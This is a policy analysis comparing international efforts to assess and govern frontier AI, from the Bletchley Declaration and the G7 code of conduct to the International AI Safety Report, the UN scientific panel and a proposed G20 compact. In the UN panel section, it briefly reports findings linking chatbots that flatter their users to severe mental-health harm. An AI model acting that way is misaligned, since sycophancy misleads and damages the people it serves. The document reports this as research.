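| Systems covered | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day | The same, plus narrow AI that could cause harm |
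| Misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons and other threats, some with probabilities | Special concern about cyber security, biotechnology and disinformation |
| Loss of control | One of three main categories of risk | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Uncertainty | Probabilities, five scenarios, and a note that some experts think the risks overstated | Capabilities are "hard to predict" |
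| Poorer countries | Not a main subject | Support for building AI capacity and closing the digital divide |

The declaration kept the British discussion paper's definition of frontier AI almost word for word, but it added narrow AI, meaning specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which the paper had left out. Under the declaration's wording, a program that helps to design dangerous proteins would count as a frontier risk even if it could do nothing else.

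The declaration left out the probabilities and scenarios from the national reviews. Its 28 governments could agree that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" because "potential" did not commit them to a probability. This vagueness helped to get both the United States and China to sign, but it also means that nobody can score the declaration as we scored the British security assessment.

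The simplest explanation for the similar wording in the declaration and the three British papers is that the UK government published the papers and hosted the negotiations. Its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that the countries agreed to the declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Negotiators must have settled nearly all of the text beforehand, and foreign governments had less than a week to study the papers. The overlap should therefore not be treated as independent confirmation of the British findings.

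The signatories made few enforceable commitments. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, to develop their own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances", and to meet again in 2024. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but gave them no legal duties.

### The G7 and the Hiroshima process

The G7 countries had started earlier, in May 2023, when they set up a process on generative AI at their summit in Hiroshima under Japan's presidency. The OECD sent member governments a questionnaire to find out where they agreed, asking them to pick the five main opportunities and the five main risks. The leading opportunities included productivity and innovation, and the leading risks included disinformation, infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy.

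These priorities are quite different from those at Bletchley, where disinformation came up mainly as something that frontier AI might amplify and copyright did not come up. This is partly because the OECD asked about generative AI in general, while the British hosts asked about the most capable models.

The method also favours widely shared worries over intense ones. Suppose all seven governments would put disinformation fifth, while four would put biological weapons first and the other three would leave them out. Disinformation would get seven picks and biological weapons four, but if a first place earned five points and a fifth place one, biological weapons would lead by 20 points to seven. With only seven governments, one government changing its mind can also reorder the list.

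The G7 moved from setting priorities to issuing instructions for companies faster than the Bletchley countries did. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, its leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Its 11 actions include testing models before release, reporting incidents, publishing a model's limitations and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme in which companies describe how they follow the code.

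Companies write these reports about themselves, so the scheme can show that a developer has an incident policy but not that the policy works. Its political support also looks weak. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that officials updated the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the texts that G7 leaders adopted in Évian the following month did not mention the process. The leaders gave more attention to protecting children online and securing supply chains.

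### How the International AI Safety Report is made

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a shared government review of frontier AI. The British government commissioned it at Bletchley, and later documents usually trace its mandate to the countries that attended. The Bletchley Declaration commits its signatories only to shared understanding and a network of research, and does not name the report, so the political mandate is looser than those later documents suggest.

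Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, has chaired the report from the start. The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which officials wrote for the first report. Together with the account of the process that Bengio and colleagues give in the 2026 edition, they describe roughly these steps:

1. The chair sets the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers.
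2. The writers draft the chapters, and outside specialists comment on them.
3. A combined draft goes to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members governments and international organisations nominate.
4. The chair and the secretariat try to get the panel to agree, over at least two meetings.
5. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides.
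6. Panel members see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

The chair therefore decides the final text, including individual phrases. Governments can object but cannot block anything. The rules also forbid policy recommendations and allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. Only the panel can submit a formal note of dissent, so a writer who is overruled cannot.

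The panel includes both officials and outsiders. Canada nominated its chief science adviser, China a professor at its Academy of Sciences and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice of July 2025. A nominee's approval does not bind the government that chose them, and a country said to have "endorsed" the report has usually only nominated a panel member. According to the 2026 edition, the panel gave "technical feedback only" and the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government.

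In climate science, by contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the policy summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) line by line, as *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains. Governments find it hard to dismiss findings they have approved themselves, but a full assessment cycle typically takes five to seven years.

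Suppose each government has a 95% chance of accepting a given sentence as drafted, independently of the others. The chance that all 32 countries and organisations on the 2026 panel accept it is then 0.95^32, or 19%. With 195 governments, it is about 1 in 22,000. Governments negotiate, so they do agree on sentences, but often only after softening them. Under Bengio's rules, the sentence stays and the objection goes in a footnote.

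The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course in which an advisory council could amend a UN report on AI if two-thirds of the council's members approved each change. This would stop one government from blocking a finding, though a bloc with two-thirds of the votes could still rewrite it.

For frontier AI, giving the chair the final say is probably the best of these rules, mainly because it is fast. If the length of tasks that AI agents can manage kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would double 13 times in five years. A report that took as long as the IPCC's would describe systems nobody used any more. The drawback is that the report depends heavily on one person's judgement and on whether readers trust that judgement.

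### Three editions and three summits

| | Interim edition | First full edition | Second edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Next summit | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
| Days before the summit | 4 | 12 | 13 |
| Who nominated panel members | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN | 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN |
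| Scope | General-purpose AI, in a first survey | A wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment | "Emerging risks" at the frontier, with forecasts and scenarios |

The 30 countries were the 28 that signed at Bletchley, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The interim edition recorded that experts disagreed about what AI could already do, how fast it would improve and how likely the extreme risks were. Yi Zeng, the Chinese panel member, wrote in the UK government's press release for that edition, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, that the writers had incorporated his major suggestions. Pouget and colleagues quote a dissent from the Irish member, who found the general tone "excessively negative".

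The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, had 100 contributing experts. The British government had planned to publish it by the end of 2024, but it came out about a month late. With a year between editions, the team issued two short "key updates", one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. Shorter updates can correct the record on a few fast-moving subjects without restarting the whole review.

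The second edition of the International AI Safety Report is 220 pages long and has 1,451 references, according to a paper by the research group BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The panel's nominees come from "over 30 countries and international organisations", in the report's words, and the contributors' page lists 29 countries and three organisations. BISI misreads the phrase as more than 30 countries alongside the EU and other organisations.

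The missing country is the United States. In July 2025 its nominee was a lawyer from the Commerce Department, but by February 2026 it had withdrawn its support, as Bengio confirmed. Even so, about a third of the writers worked at American institutions, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the draft. If the report had required unanimity, losing the country with most of the leading companies might have stopped it, but under Bengio's rules the withdrawal only removed one adviser.

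The summits made uneven use of the report. Donelan had predicted that the interim edition would play a "substantial role" in Seoul. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU committed there to identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. China attended but did not sign. The interim edition could inform such thresholds but could not propose any, because its rules forbid recommendations.

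At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts shifted the focus to investment, access and public benefit. In their statement, the leaders praised the earlier summits' work on safety but did not mention the report those summits had produced, which had been finished for the Paris meeting. China signed the statement. The United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had commissioned the report. The British refused partly because they thought the statement did too little on national security.

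India received the second edition more warmly. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, contributed a foreword, and his British counterpart wrote in a separate foreword that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report. Vaishnaw welcomed model testing and danger thresholds, but he also tied safety in poorer countries to inclusion, strong institutions and fair access to computing power and data. The report is about emerging risks at the frontier and has little on these conditions.

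The reports probably had little influence on the summit texts because they came out so close to the summits. Diplomats negotiate such statements for weeks or months, and a ministry that first saw the interim edition on publication had only four days, including a weekend. Panel members saw drafts earlier and could brief their governments, but parliaments, charities and most officials had no early access. Publishing two months before each summit would make the findings somewhat less current but give many more people time to use them.

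### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in 2025. The panel's 40 members come from all five UN regions and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Its role is scientific rather than regulatory, according to UN India's *AI explained*. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel's preliminary report of 1 July 2026 covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, human rights and the economy, which makes it much broader than the *International AI Safety Report*. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It argues that poorer countries lack both access to AI and influence over how it develops. It also documents links between chatbots that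 flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

Five days later, all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had told governments at the report's launch not to wait. "We can no longer say we did not know," he said (UN News, 2026). The co-chairs made no policy recommendations, because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

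Policy specialists had mixed views of the dialogue in a private discussion later that month, summarised by Tanner and colleagues. Several saw it as the first real chance for governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America to shape global AI governance, while others found its discussions abstract. The specialists also pointed out that the panel has a three-year term, but the dialogue it is meant to inform has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the report itself, arguing in the title of their article that it "does not establish its independence".

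In 2024 Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different approach to the UN, with two complementary reports. Independent scientists would write a fast, narrow one on advanced AI. Governments would help to write a slower, broader one through the UN, so that they would feel bound to take it seriously. The *International AI Safety Report* largely fulfils the first half of this plan, and its second edition narrowed its scope partly to complement the UN's work. But the UN panel is also made up of independent scientists. It offers breadth and a global membership, but governments do not approve its text line by line, so it lacks the political commitment that such approval brings.

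Having the same chair also makes agreement between the two reports less informative. If two unrelated teams each have a 20% chance of missing a serious error, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they share sources, methods and senior people, the chance could be close to 20%. For example, both reports describe much the same dilemma, in which evidence of harm may become clear only when it is too late to act. That may well be right, but a minister should not count it as two separate findings.

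### Objections and replies

The *International AI Safety Report* uses only published evidence, and Pouget and colleagues criticise the interim edition for having no way to take in classified material, company data or the views of the public. This is a bigger problem for AI than for climate change, because much of the newest information about frontier models belongs to the companies that build them. In partial response, companies were asked to comment on drafts of later editions. This lets them correct mistakes they spot but does not require them to reveal anything awkward.

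There is still a good case for keeping the rule. Readers can look up a published source and judge it themselves, but nobody outside government can check the intelligence behind the British security assessment of 2023. Classified evidence would also be hard to share with a panel that includes China. A reasonable compromise would be for testing institutes to publish more of their findings so that the writers can cite them.

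The Irish complaint about tone has lasted longer. Critics argue that a report on the risks of the most capable systems will make AI as a whole look more dangerous than it is and draw attention away from harms that already affect many people. The second edition is more open to this criticism than the first because it dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Pouget and colleagues observed that even the interim edition left out face recognition and recommendation algorithms, which already have large effects on society.

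Bengio argues in defence that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies can cover the rest. The choice of subject does not by itself bias the findings, and the 2026 report, whose topics include scams, unreliable systems, jobs and people's reliance on AI, is less apocalyptic than the criticism suggests. Two Princeton researchers known for their scepticism about dramatic forecasts also contributed, Sayash Kapoor as a writer and Arvind Narayanan as a senior adviser. But Bengio, as chair, chose them and had the final say on the text. He is also prominent among the scientists who warn of catastrophe, so readers who doubt such warnings have some reason to want more than one person to have the final say.

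A few rich countries dominate the process. Pouget and colleagues note that the British government set the procedures on its own and that most of the few dozen countries involved were wealthy. Nearly all the institutions listed beside the 2026 writers are in North America or Europe, and none is in Africa, Latin America or India. The advisers and reviewers are more varied. Early in 2025 the British government agreed to provide the secretariat until the report had a permanent international home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) page. More than a year later, after the New Delhi summit, a minister told the UK Parliament that Britain still provided the secretariat.

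If more countries took part, the questions would probably change, as well as who writes the reviews. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with little AI industry may reasonably care more about getting useful systems than about controlling the most dangerous ones.

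Finally, neither report can compel anyone to act, and nor can the IPCC. Both AI reports present their neutrality as the reason governments of all kinds can use them. This approach works only if someone else turns the findings into commitments. The summits were supposed to do this, but after Seoul they mostly moved on to other subjects.

### A compact or a convention

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered to broker a global agreement on AI during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants G20 members to agree to it at their summit in November 2027,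 and that he accepted governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. If the five-month doubling time that the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks continued, models at the time of the summit would be completing tasks more than five times as long as when he named the plan.

The compact rests on Burnham's four principles of human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. Openness and independent checks are the easiest to turn into rules, since an inspector can find out whether a company reported an incident on time or let an expert in. Human control is much harder because, as the directors of the AI Security Institute had just told Burnham, nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. A country could commit to it in good faith and be unable to prove it had achieved it. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will publish proposed international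 standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those will show how far anyone can test for human control.

Agreement is harder to reach in the G20 than it was at Bletchley, because G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus and five of the 21 members (Argentina, Mexico, Russia, South Africa and the African Union) did not sign the Bletchley Declaration. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

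The United States and China are moving in different directions. An American executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but rules out any compulsory licence. The same month, 34 other countries joined the United States in a pro-growth statement on AI. China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Given its executive order, the United States might accept the compact's wording on independent checks if the checks were voluntary, but this would make the compact less useful as well as easier to agree on.

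British members of Parliament are considering something stronger than a G20 compact. Alongside its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a call for evidence on how the UK could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency. A compact would most likely be a political promise, like the Bletchley Declaration, whereas a convention is usually a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it and can set up inspections or a permanent secretariat. Treaties also take longer to negotiate, and a country that dislikes the result can stay out.

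Governments can take a long time to ratify a treaty after signing it. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, in September 2024. In June 2026 a member of the House of Lords was still asking ministers when they intended to ratify it, according to the UK Parliament record.

The call for evidence would be most useful if it produced answers negotiators could use. Companies could explain which checks they already accept in one country and would accept in all. Testing institutes could describe what an inspector would need to see to verify a claim about human control. Governments outside the G7 could say what they would want in return for signing, which the UN's consultation suggests would include computing power and training. Witnesses could also advise on whether to start with a small group of willing countries or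 wait for the United States and China.

On 27 November the Foreign Office told the UK Parliament that it would give full details of its G20 priorities after the Miami summit. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, and Business Quarter reports that the government has no timetable for one. Starting with international principles would help companies, which would prefer one set of rules to twenty. But if the G20 fails to agree in November 2027, Britain will have waited another year and still have neither a compact nor a law.
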